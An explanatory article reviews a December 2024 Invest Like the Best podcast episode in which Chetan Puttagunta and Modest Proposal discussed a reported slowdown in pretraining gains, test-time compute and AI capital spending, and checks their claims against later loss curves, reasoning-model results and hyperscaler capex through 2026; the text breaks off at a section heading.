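# Chetan Puttagunta and Modest Proposal on AI scaling and capital: the December 2024 Invest Like the Best episode and how its claims held up

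## The episode and the reports of a scaling slowdown

Invest Like the Best's *Capital, Compute & AI Scaling* (2024) is a 95-minute podcast conversation about the worry, new at the time, that making language models bigger no longer improved them as much as it used to. Patrick O'Shaughnessy, who hosts the show, released it on 6 December 2024 as episode 400. His guests were Chetan Puttagunta, a general partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, and an anonymous investor who goes by the name Modest Proposal and manages a large pool of money invested in listed shares. Both had been on the show before, though never together. They started from the slowdown and asked what it would mean for AI progress, spending on data centres and competition between companies.

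The official transcript requires a login. Anyone can read a full text at LongPort's *In the past six to eight weeks, the investment logic of AI*, but it is a poor record because it is a Chinese translation machine-translated back into English, without speaker labels. "Verifier" has become "validator", Puttagunta appears as "Jason", and the name of a model with 405 billion parameters has apparently become a speed of 40.5 trillion results a second. The text keeps the gist but not the exact words, and in places a reader has to guess the speaker from the preceding question or the speaker's job.

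Benchmark buys small early stakes in start-ups. Puttagunta described a fund of $500 million that aims to make about 30 investments, so a model developer that needed $1 billion for a first training run would have used up two funds. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the firm had made 25 AI investments, four of them in infrastructure and nearly all the others in companies that build products on AI models. He thought such companies would do better if the underlying models changed more slowly, which gave him a reason to favor the conclusion he reached.

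Modest Proposal's holdings are unknown. In an earlier episode, *AI Commoditization and Capital Dynamics*, O'Shaughnessy introduced him as an investor in both private and public markets, but in the December 2024 episode Modest Proposal spoke mainly about shares. He estimated that 40 to 45% of market value (apparently of the S&P 500 index) was a direct bet on AI, so almost every fund manager needed a view on whether scaling would continue.

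### Pretraining, scaling laws and test-time compute

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Developers track its errors with a single number, the loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Then, in post-training, they adjust the model further, for instance with human feedback on its answers.

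A scaling law is an empirical regularity by which the loss falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Its simplest form is

L = a·C^(-b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute that goes into training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of actual training runs. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The next factor of ten takes another 11% off what remains. Halving the loss at this rate takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times as much.

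Diminishing returns don't show that a scaling law has failed, because the formula already includes them. Bad news about scaling in 2024 had to mean either that the loss was higher than the curve predicted, or that the loss matched the curve but the resulting abilities were disappointing. People on both sides of the argument often failed to distinguish the two.

The evidence behind the curves came from much smaller models than those of 2024. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, the classic 2020 work covered models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Chinchilla study of 2022 went up to 16 billion. Its researchers found that every fourfold increase in compute calls for a model twice as large and twice as much text, but they did not establish whether this would hold at larger scales. By their rule, a hundredfold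 increase in compute requires ten times as much text, so a developer that buys more chips can run short of training data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic and one of the researchers behind the 2020 work, has compared scaling to a chemical reaction with three ingredients, which stops when any one runs out.

Even if the scaling curve holds perfectly, it doesn't show what a larger model will be able to do. Suppose the loss, measured in natural logarithms, starts at 2.0. The model then gives the right next token a typical probability of e^(-2), or about 13.5%. With ten times the compute and b = 0.05, the loss falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to about 17%. Those figures are not enough to predict whether the new model will be able to fix a bug in unfamiliar code. Modest Proposal raised this problem in the episode. He said people had been asking for a year or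 more what GPT-5, the expected successor to OpenAI's GPT-4, would bring if the scaling laws held, and that the only answer anyone had was a lower training loss and better next-token prediction.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses during inference, when the finished model is answering a question, rather than during training. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), a Reuters article, describes a simple version in which a model generates several possible answers, evaluates them and picks the best, instead of committing to one immediately. Puttagunta described much the same process, with a verifier, a program or model that judges which candidate answers are worth pursuing. He pictured a new scaling chart with time on a logarithmic horizontal axis and intelligence on the vertical axis.

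The leading example in late 2024 was o1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) that OpenAI had released in September. Noam Brown, who worked on it, often illustrated the idea with poker. Letting a bot think for 20 seconds in a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer, though that result comes from only one game. Hu and Tong also noted that o1 depended on further training on top of an existing base model, so more thinking time was only part of the method.

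### The reports of November 2024

Over the weekend of 9 and 10 November, The Information published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati, about OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the reporters had learned that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better at language but not reliably better at programming, and it might cost more to run. OpenAI researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training text. The company had filled some of the gap with synthetic data produced by other models, and one employee saw a risk that Orion would resemble those older models. All of this came from unnamed people. The reporters also wrote that Orion could test a core assumption of the field,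 in an excerpt carried by Slashdot's *OpenAI and Others Seek New Path To Smarter AI* on Monday 11 November.

That same Monday, 11 November, Reuters published the one important on-the-record statement. It came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest believers in scaling, who had left that year to start a new lab, Safe Superintelligence. He told the reporters, Hu and Tong, that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Plateaued" is their paraphrase; they quoted him directly on a return to an "age of wonder and discovery". Hu and Tong relied on three unnamed sources for the claim that researchers at major labs had met delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4. Five people told them that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI were working on their own versions of test-time compute.

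Bloomberg's report was out by 14 November, when the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quoted from it, and NDTV republished it in full. It went furthest in spelling out who had said what:

- Two people said that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets after a first round of training that ended in September. It did badly on coding questions outside its training data, and the company did not consider it as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.
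- Three people said that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations.
- Two people described trouble with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's new family. One of them said it did beat the older Opus in tests, though by less than its size and cost should have bought.

Google DeepMind replied that it was pleased with Gemini's progress. OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic had removed the words "coming soon" for Opus from its website and called that a marketing decision.

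Three news organisations published similar stories within a week, which makes it hard to believe that nothing was wrong. But they may have shared some sources, and Reuters and Bloomberg gave no loss figures, so readers could not tell whether loss had departed from the scaling curve. The insiders described disappointment. For *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, an article in TIME, Booth (2024) asked Jaime Sevilla about this. Sevilla directs Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. After conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic, he had the sense that people there had expected a model that could already write a PhD thesis.

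More importantly, Sevilla also said that GPT-4 had used about a hundred times the compute of GPT-3 and had arrived 33 months after it. Another hundredfold step would need up to a million GPUs, the chips that train these models, and no known cluster was that large. If so, Orion's increase in compute was much smaller than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and people who compared the two gains were overlooking this. On the illustrative law above, a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 21% and a tenfold increase by 11%, so that difference alone could explain some of the disappointment.

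### Amodei, Altman and Clark

Amodei's fullest answer is in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. The interview came out on 11 November, so he probably recorded it before he had seen the press reports, but Anthropic referred Bloomberg to it as a response. He argued from experience that people had given reasons why scaling must stop at every stage, and each time researchers had found a way around the obstacle or more scale had removed it. He took the data shortage seriously but bet that it could be overcome through reasoning models and synthetic data, as with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. He also allowed that models might one day stop improving for reasons nobody understood, though he had seen no evidence of it. He called scaling laws "empirical regularities" in a remark that Bloomberg quoted, and said he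 would bet on them continuing but was not certain. He gave no date for Claude 3.5 Opus.

An Anthropic spokesperson was firmer, telling Booth, "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". This is consistent with the Bloomberg story, because a model can reach its predicted loss and still do worse on coding or reasoning tests than the people who paid for it had hoped.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "there is no wall" on X, as Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) reported. Booth explains that Altman was answering Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the scaling approach, who had just claimed vindication. Altman gave no argument or data, and he had recently told Reddit users that GPT-5 would not come out that year. Everyone in this exchange had a stake in whether scaling was slowing. A slowdown could frighten the investors OpenAI and Anthropic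 depended on, while Sutskever's young company, which had less money and fewer chips than its rivals, stood to gain if size mattered less.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied after the episode in *Import AI 395*, the 23 December issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2024). OpenAI had just announced o3, the successor to o1. It scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best earlier result was 2%. Clark granted that talk of a wall was true "in a very narrow sense", since larger models had been gaining less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought it false in the larger sense, because developers could now also scale the computing done after training. He noted that the best-scoring version of o3 used 170 times the compute of the low-scoring one. He expected the next step to combine larger base models with more reasoning training,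 and progress to be faster in 2025 than in 2024.

### How far the guests went, and what would have changed their minds

Puttagunta's opening account looks too strong. In the LongPort text, he says there was a general consensus that all the labs had seen some levelling-off in pretraining. He attributes the levelling-off to a shortage of human writing, which people had expected since late 2022, and to the failure of synthetic data to make up for it. He says the labs' leaders had publicly acknowledged this. Sutskever had said something close to it about pretraining, but Amodei and Altman had said nearly the opposite.

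Late in the conversation, one of the guests (the text does not make clear which) gave a more careful version. The speaker pointed out that the models were still improving, though by less than people had expected given the compute that had gone into them, and that nobody had reported that they had stopped. The speaker also thought that no one who had looked closely would say AI progress was over, and that the question was which axis it would move along. This view is much closer to Clark's than to Marcus's, and it is about as strong a claim as the November reports support.

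Both guests acknowledged that their views could soon be outdated. Modest Proposal said that everything they were saying could be wrong in three months. He was thinking of Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3, which were then in training on what he believed were the largest clusters ever. He recalled that only four months earlier, bigger pretraining runs had seemed clearly the right approach.

Near the end, O'Shaughnessy asked what outcome in the next six months would confound them most. Puttagunta said it would be a return of gains from pretraining, driven by a breakthrough in synthetic data. Developers would then have reason to consider clusters costing tens of billions of dollars again, and soon one costing a hundred billion. He added that developers had used up the text but were far from using up video and audio, so models might still surprise people there. Modest Proposal said he would look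 for the same thing. If a lab announced that its results justified continuing along the old scaling curve, he would have to reconsider the question, whatever he believed at the time. He was also watching Llama closely, partly because Meta might stop giving it away.

These tests are fair but imprecise, since neither guest named a benchmark or a margin that would count as a strong result. Modest Proposal treated Llama 4 as evidence on whether pretraining was still worthwhile, while Puttagunta said it hardly mattered whether Llama 4 was a great leap over Llama 3, because even a small gain in efficiency would greatly benefit the developers who built on it.

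## Did pretraining level off, and did test-time compute replace it?

Puttagunta thought that bigger training runs needed more text than people had written, and that synthetic data had not filled the gap. Specialist and private collections remained, but in the LongPort text he calls them too small to matter when progress comes in factors of ten. He concluded that gains from pretraining would flatten and that progress would have to come from the compute a model uses to answer.

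He was right that pretraining was leveling off, at least at OpenAI, where it barely improved for another year. Much of the progress in that time came from reinforcement learning, which the guests hardly mentioned. Pretraining then improved faster than at any time since 2022.

### Getting more out of the same text

Developers can learn to make better use of the finite supply of human writing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, so a model trained on the 2025 text could match one trained on the 2019 text with about a twelfth of the compute. Better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient.

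Part of that gain came from collecting more text, since the 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens. Developers can't repeat that increase once they have scraped the whole internet. The rest came from choosing text more carefully, which may matter less at the frontier because a very large model has room to absorb poor text along with the good. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They assume the labs use it widely and see no particular reason to think it is failing, but if it did fail, they expect the main source of pretraining progress would stall. So the premise Puttagunta's argument relied on most is still unsettled.

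The start-up Magic published a scaling curve in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), which gives the loss on private code its models had not seen, for four training runs from about 10^21 to 10^24 operations. The loss fell from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194. The first two tenfold increases in compute each cut it by 9 to 10%, and the last by only 4%. Magic also matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, so its better training recipe helped more than another tenfold increase in compute would have.

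### OpenAI's flat years and the drop of 2026

Large labs rarely share their pretraining losses, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed his company's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He did so because he wanted the labs to adopt common safety limits based on these losses. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on held-out code from its own codebase. Log-perplexity is the loss in natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

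The first three losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last comes from *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The right-hand column converts each loss into a typical probability, e^(-loss).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right next token |
|---|---|---|
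| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out how little GPT-5.2 differs from GPT-4 on this measure, despite being released almost three years later. On that reading, OpenAI's progress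 between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

The one exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Developers paid 15 times as much for its input as for GPT-4o's and 10 times as much for its output, according to the web note *GPT 4.5*, which treats the model as a sign that scaling laws were finished. But *Don't Worry About the Vase* apparently reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. If so, the extra size did improve prediction, but not enough to justify the price.

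The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the loss started falling again because OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. In gw's view, OpenAI could then apply two years of research at once, on chips it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud, later GPT-5.5, as the result of two years of research. The research firm SemiAnalysis also believed that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used base models from the GPT-4o era, as 机器之心's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* reports, though OpenAI has never confirmed it. Pachocki told reporters at the GPT-5.5 launch that the last two years had been "surprisingly slow", according to natural20's *The last two years have been surprisingly slow* (2026).

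If gw is right, Puttagunta observed a real slowdown but got its cause wrong. A shortage of text would have affected every lab and should have got worse with time, whereas one company's engineering trouble could end as soon as it found a fix. The published data can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include how much compute or synthetic text went into each model.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the chart's shape might be an artefact of measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it. Loss per token depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some improvement during the flat years. The test text is also code, so a model trained on more code could score better without predicting ordinary prose any better.

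Loss has also fallen at Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve goes back to the first Claude of 2023 and drops sharply for an unreleased model of November 2026. The same article reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23, so the hundredfold step that Sevilla described puts GPT-4 at around 3×10^25. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used at most about three times as much compute as GPT-4, a model from early 2023. Better methods and data must account for much of the difference between them.

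METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself, a source of progress that the guests' two scaling curves leave out.

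### What reinforcement learning added

A model has to be trained to use extra time when answering, but much of the episode treats test-time compute as something a developer can switch on in an existing model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the results, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that scored well more likely. This happens after pretraining and before any customer asks a question, so it is neither the pretraining nor the test-time compute that the guests contrasted.

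Three o1 researchers describe the effect in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had spent much of two and a half years trying to make models better at mathematics, often with specialized systems. A model trained with the new method outperformed all of them. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong, went back and tried another approach. Lightman had doubted that a model which only predicts the next token would ever do this.

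GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores are apparently from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A 22-point gain would take about 19 months at the faster rate and more than three and a half years at the slower one.

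In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, and says only that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so the timing does not neatly fit a simple handover from pretraining. Pretraining also continued to matter alongside reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, about half of recent progress came from outside pretraining and about half still depended on it.

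### Search, verifiers and the limits Puttagunta saw

Puttagunta did not expect test-time compute to scale without limit. He thought the search might soon run out of useful candidate answers, or the verifier might fail to tell good candidates from bad ones, however much compute it had. He added that a base model's knowledge is limited, and that thinking longer doesn't remove limits that come from its training data.

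A small calculation shows how the two limits work. Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts include at least one success is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. If the chance per attempt is 0%, the result stays at zero for any n. An average can hide this. A model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the other nineteen also averages 5%, and repeated attempts won't help it at all.

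Even when the candidate answers include a right one, the system still has to select it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, a hundred attempts give about 5 right answers and 95 wrong ones. If a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, it passes 4.5 right and 9.5 wrong on average, so an answer picked at random from those is right only 32% of the time. Making a thousand attempts doesn't change that share, but reducing the proportion of wrong answers the verifier accepts to 1% raises it to 83%.

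Searching harder against a flawed verifier can make results worse. In a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) tested beam search, in which a verifier scores partial solutions and the model continues only from the best. With few attempts, it beat the simpler method of writing complete answers and picking the highest-scoring one, but with many attempts it fell behind. On the easier problems it showed signs of over-optimisation, close to what Puttagunta feared, in which the search increasingly found wrong answers that the verifier scored highly.

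How much test-time compute helps depends on the task. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Noam Brown contrasts solving a Sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid, with naming the capital of Bhutan, where checking an answer is as hard as knowing it. More thinking helps with the Sudoku but not with the capital. Travel plans, legal advice and business strategy fall in between, since a bad answer may look fine for months.

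o1 also works differently from the parallel search that Puttagunta described. It mainly writes one long chain of reasoning, in which it tries an approach, notices a mistake and changes course. Much of the checking happens inside that chain, so the model can answer without a separate verifier choosing among finished candidates. The two methods can be combined, however, as OpenAI did for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where its model reached gold-medal level.

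In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three-person team behind that result describes using both longer chains of reasoning and several agents working in parallel. Thinking time had grown from about a tenth of a minute to about 100 minutes in a year. The team had also made progress on tasks that are hard to verify, such as proofs in ordinary language, though it still paid former medallists to grade the final proofs. Despite a lot of compute, the model did not solve the sixth and hardest problem, but it returned "no answer" rather than presenting a wrong proof as correct.

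In mid-2025, Alex Wei of that team thought the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, were still very far away. By November 2026, gw was referring in passing to the OpenAI model that "solved NS", evidently the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven.

### What a hundredfold increase in compute buys

Ord worked out exchange rates between the different uses of compute from labs' published charts. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, o1's accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% when it used 100 times as much compute to answer. Ord found similar slopes for several other models and tests, though some flattened out earlier. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute, so the first tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points, and adding another 30 took a further tenfold increase.

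If every question had a 20% chance of success per attempt, about seven independent, perfectly checked attempts would reach 80%, which is far better than this. The comparison is loose because o1 lengthens one chain of reasoning instead of making separate attempts, but the gap between 7 and 100 suggests how much uneven difficulty and imperfect checking reduce the benefit of extra compute in practice.

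Scores rose more slowly with reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase took o1 from about 33% to 66%, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. Early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. But a July 2025 chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would multiply the total training cost by 5.5.

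Ord concluded in October 2025 that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that, because pretraining had also stalled, AI progress would rely mostly on longer, more expensive answers. He made the guests' argument more carefully, but pretraining picked up again within months.

Extra thinking time also can't always replace a larger model. Snell gave the same total compute to a small model with extra thinking time and a model about 14 times as large that answered directly. The small model generally did better on easy questions or when it had few questions to answer over its lifetime. The large model did better on hard questions. It also did better under heavy use, because a developer pretrains a model once but needs compute for extra thinking on every question.

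### The forecast of AGI in 2025

One guest, apparently Puttagunta, predicted that AI would be at or very near artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025. In the LongPort text, he defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that in certain cases outperforms people at economically valuable tasks, and says it is easy to argue that such a system already exists. OpenAI's charter defines it much more strictly, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The guest's example was a system that would arrange an entire trip from a user's description, which OpenAI's executives had led him to expect in 2025.

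That kind of product arrived on time. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025 and built its abilities into ChatGPT in July. It could search for trips and fill in booking forms, but the user had to take over for steps such as entering payment details. Booking a trip is a weak test of general intelligence, since a system could do it well and still fail at most office jobs.

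Software work gives a better measure of how far agents had come. METR tracks how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, for an agent to complete it 50% of the time. Among models released in 2025, that length doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

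Under a stricter definition, the forecast was too early. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*, that he expected one within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a less demanding definition, "Minimal AGI". On 25 November 2026 Legg gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

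## Would spending on AI become smaller and easier to predict?

Modest Proposal thought that a move from pretraining to test-time compute would suit the companies that pay for AI, because they could stop putting tens of billions of dollars into a model before it had earned anything and could build data centres in step with demand. He gave no forecast for capital expenditure (capex), the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, and he expected construction to run at full speed until 2026 or 2027 in any case. Even so, the spending he described was much more restrained than what followed. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $245 billion on capex in 2024, and they plan to spend about three times as much in 2026.

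### Paying before the customers arrive

Modest Proposal had earlier compared AI spending to Pascal's wager, in which a small stake is worth risking for an infinite prize. In the LongPort text, he says the wager was easy to accept at $1 billion or $5 billion, but the stake was quickly approaching $20 billion or $50 billion. A developer would spend the money over 9 to 12 months of training, adjust the model, release it and hope for revenue. By then the developer would already be paying for the next model. With test-time compute, more of the cost comes when someone uses the model, so costs rise and fall with use.

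Suppose one developer spends $30 billion on a training run and keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. To break even, it needs $50 billion of revenue (30/0.6) before a better model replaces this one. A second developer spends nothing up front, but its model uses so much computing per answer that serving customers takes 80 cents of each dollar. A third has the same model as the second but, to be sure of having enough chips, signs contracts for $40 billion of computing that it must pay for whether it uses it or not. That is enough to serve $50 billion of demand.

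| What customers want to buy | Profit if the developer trains first | Profit if it pays per query | Profit if it commits to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | −$15 billion | $5 billion | −$15 billion |
| $50 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

Paying per query protects the developer when demand is weak, as Modest Proposal argued, although paying for a giant training run first earns more once revenue passes $75 billion. The third developer loses that protection by committing to capacity in advance. With $25 billion of demand, it loses exactly as much as the developer that paid for the training run, and with $100 billion it has to turn away half its customers. The second developer avoids both problems only because the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, own the chips and bear the risk,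 yet Modest Proposal thought the shift would be especially good for them.

### Ordering capacity years ahead

He knew that supply responds slowly to demand. He had opened his earlier episode of Invest Like the Best with the commodity markets of the mid-2000s, when China's demand surged and supply could not keep up. In the December 2024 conversation, he said that people at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, saw it as a logistics business that predicts demand and builds for it over several years. The rush after ChatGPT had disrupted this planning, because nobody can add a data centre in three weeks. He hoped that inference would make demand predictable again, so companies could stop looking for every idle nuclear plant in the country.

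Companies can take years to finance and build a gigawatt of capacity, which can cost as much as $50 billion, according to an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported by The Information. In *Brian Mushonga and Will Thrower*, Rhodes interviewed the two investors in March 2026 about what was delaying construction. Mushonga said that a turbine ordered from Siemens Energy would probably arrive in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Thrower said that buyers were reserving memory chips two or three years ahead. Their firm owns shares in several suppliers that benefit from these shortages, so they have a reason to emphasize them, but the buyers' own commitments also suggest long waits.

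*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. The purchases alone are more than four times its capex for the year. Meta's commitments were close to $700 billion, including $279 billion of future data centre leases, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

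Anthropic, which is much smaller, disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. Fortune described the filing in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. So a developer can buy some capacity as demand arrives, but the price may be high enough to wipe out its profit. Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of this expense because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

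So far, buyers have had more trouble getting chips than finding uses for them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that customers were taking up capacity almost as fast as the company installed it, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Thrower told Rhodes that seven-year-old chips were still fully in use, and that owners were renewing contracts on three-year-old ones at higher prices. In Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer described moving the same computing power between developing models, internal work and serving customers. A developer that can do this still has to guess its total needs, but doesn't have to guess years ahead how much each use will require.

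### Capex from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from the companies' financial results, including those of Amazon and Meta (2026). The 2026 figures come from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's quarterly figure, which comes from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). All figures are in billions of dollars and follow the calendar year.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for all of 2026, as of October |
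|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | 79 | about 220 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 45 | about 170 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 51 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 35 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 245 | about 410 | about 210 | 720–740 |

The companies don't all count leases in the same way, but the differences are small compared with the growth in spending. Amazon spent about as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024. The companies haven't given figures for 2027 yet, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four together will probably pass $1 trillion. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Melissa Otto of the research firm Visible Alpha put expected spending for the sector at $1.2 trillion.

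Not all of this spending is for AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the AI share at roughly 75% for these four companies and Oracle, and Modest Proposal pointed out that ordinary storage and computing were still growing and also needed money. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. According to EMARKETER, Amazon cited the cost of memory when it raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion.

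His argument depended on pretraining staying flat, and it didn't, so 2026 is an unfair test. The better test is 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for two years and reasoning models were spreading quickly. The four companies still raised their capex by about two-thirds that year.

Spending did not become easier to predict either. In May 2024, Rhodes and Mushonga presented $195 billion of big-tech capex in 2025 as a shocking forecast, and the four companies spent about twice that. Estimates of Microsoft's 2026 spending rose from at least $140 billion in January to $190 billion in the spring, as Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported, then fell to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. Microsoft made the last cut because other companies were late delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum.

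Costs have not matched income either, at least in cash. AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $51 billion on capex. Fitzgerald found that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, had fallen by 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the latest twelve months. It was negative in the latest quarter for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because its accounts spread capex over several years. Alphabet, for example, spreads the cost of a server over about six years and of a data centre over as many as 40. But Modest Proposal had hoped that inference would close this gap between paying and earning.

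### Training, inference and the giant run that never came

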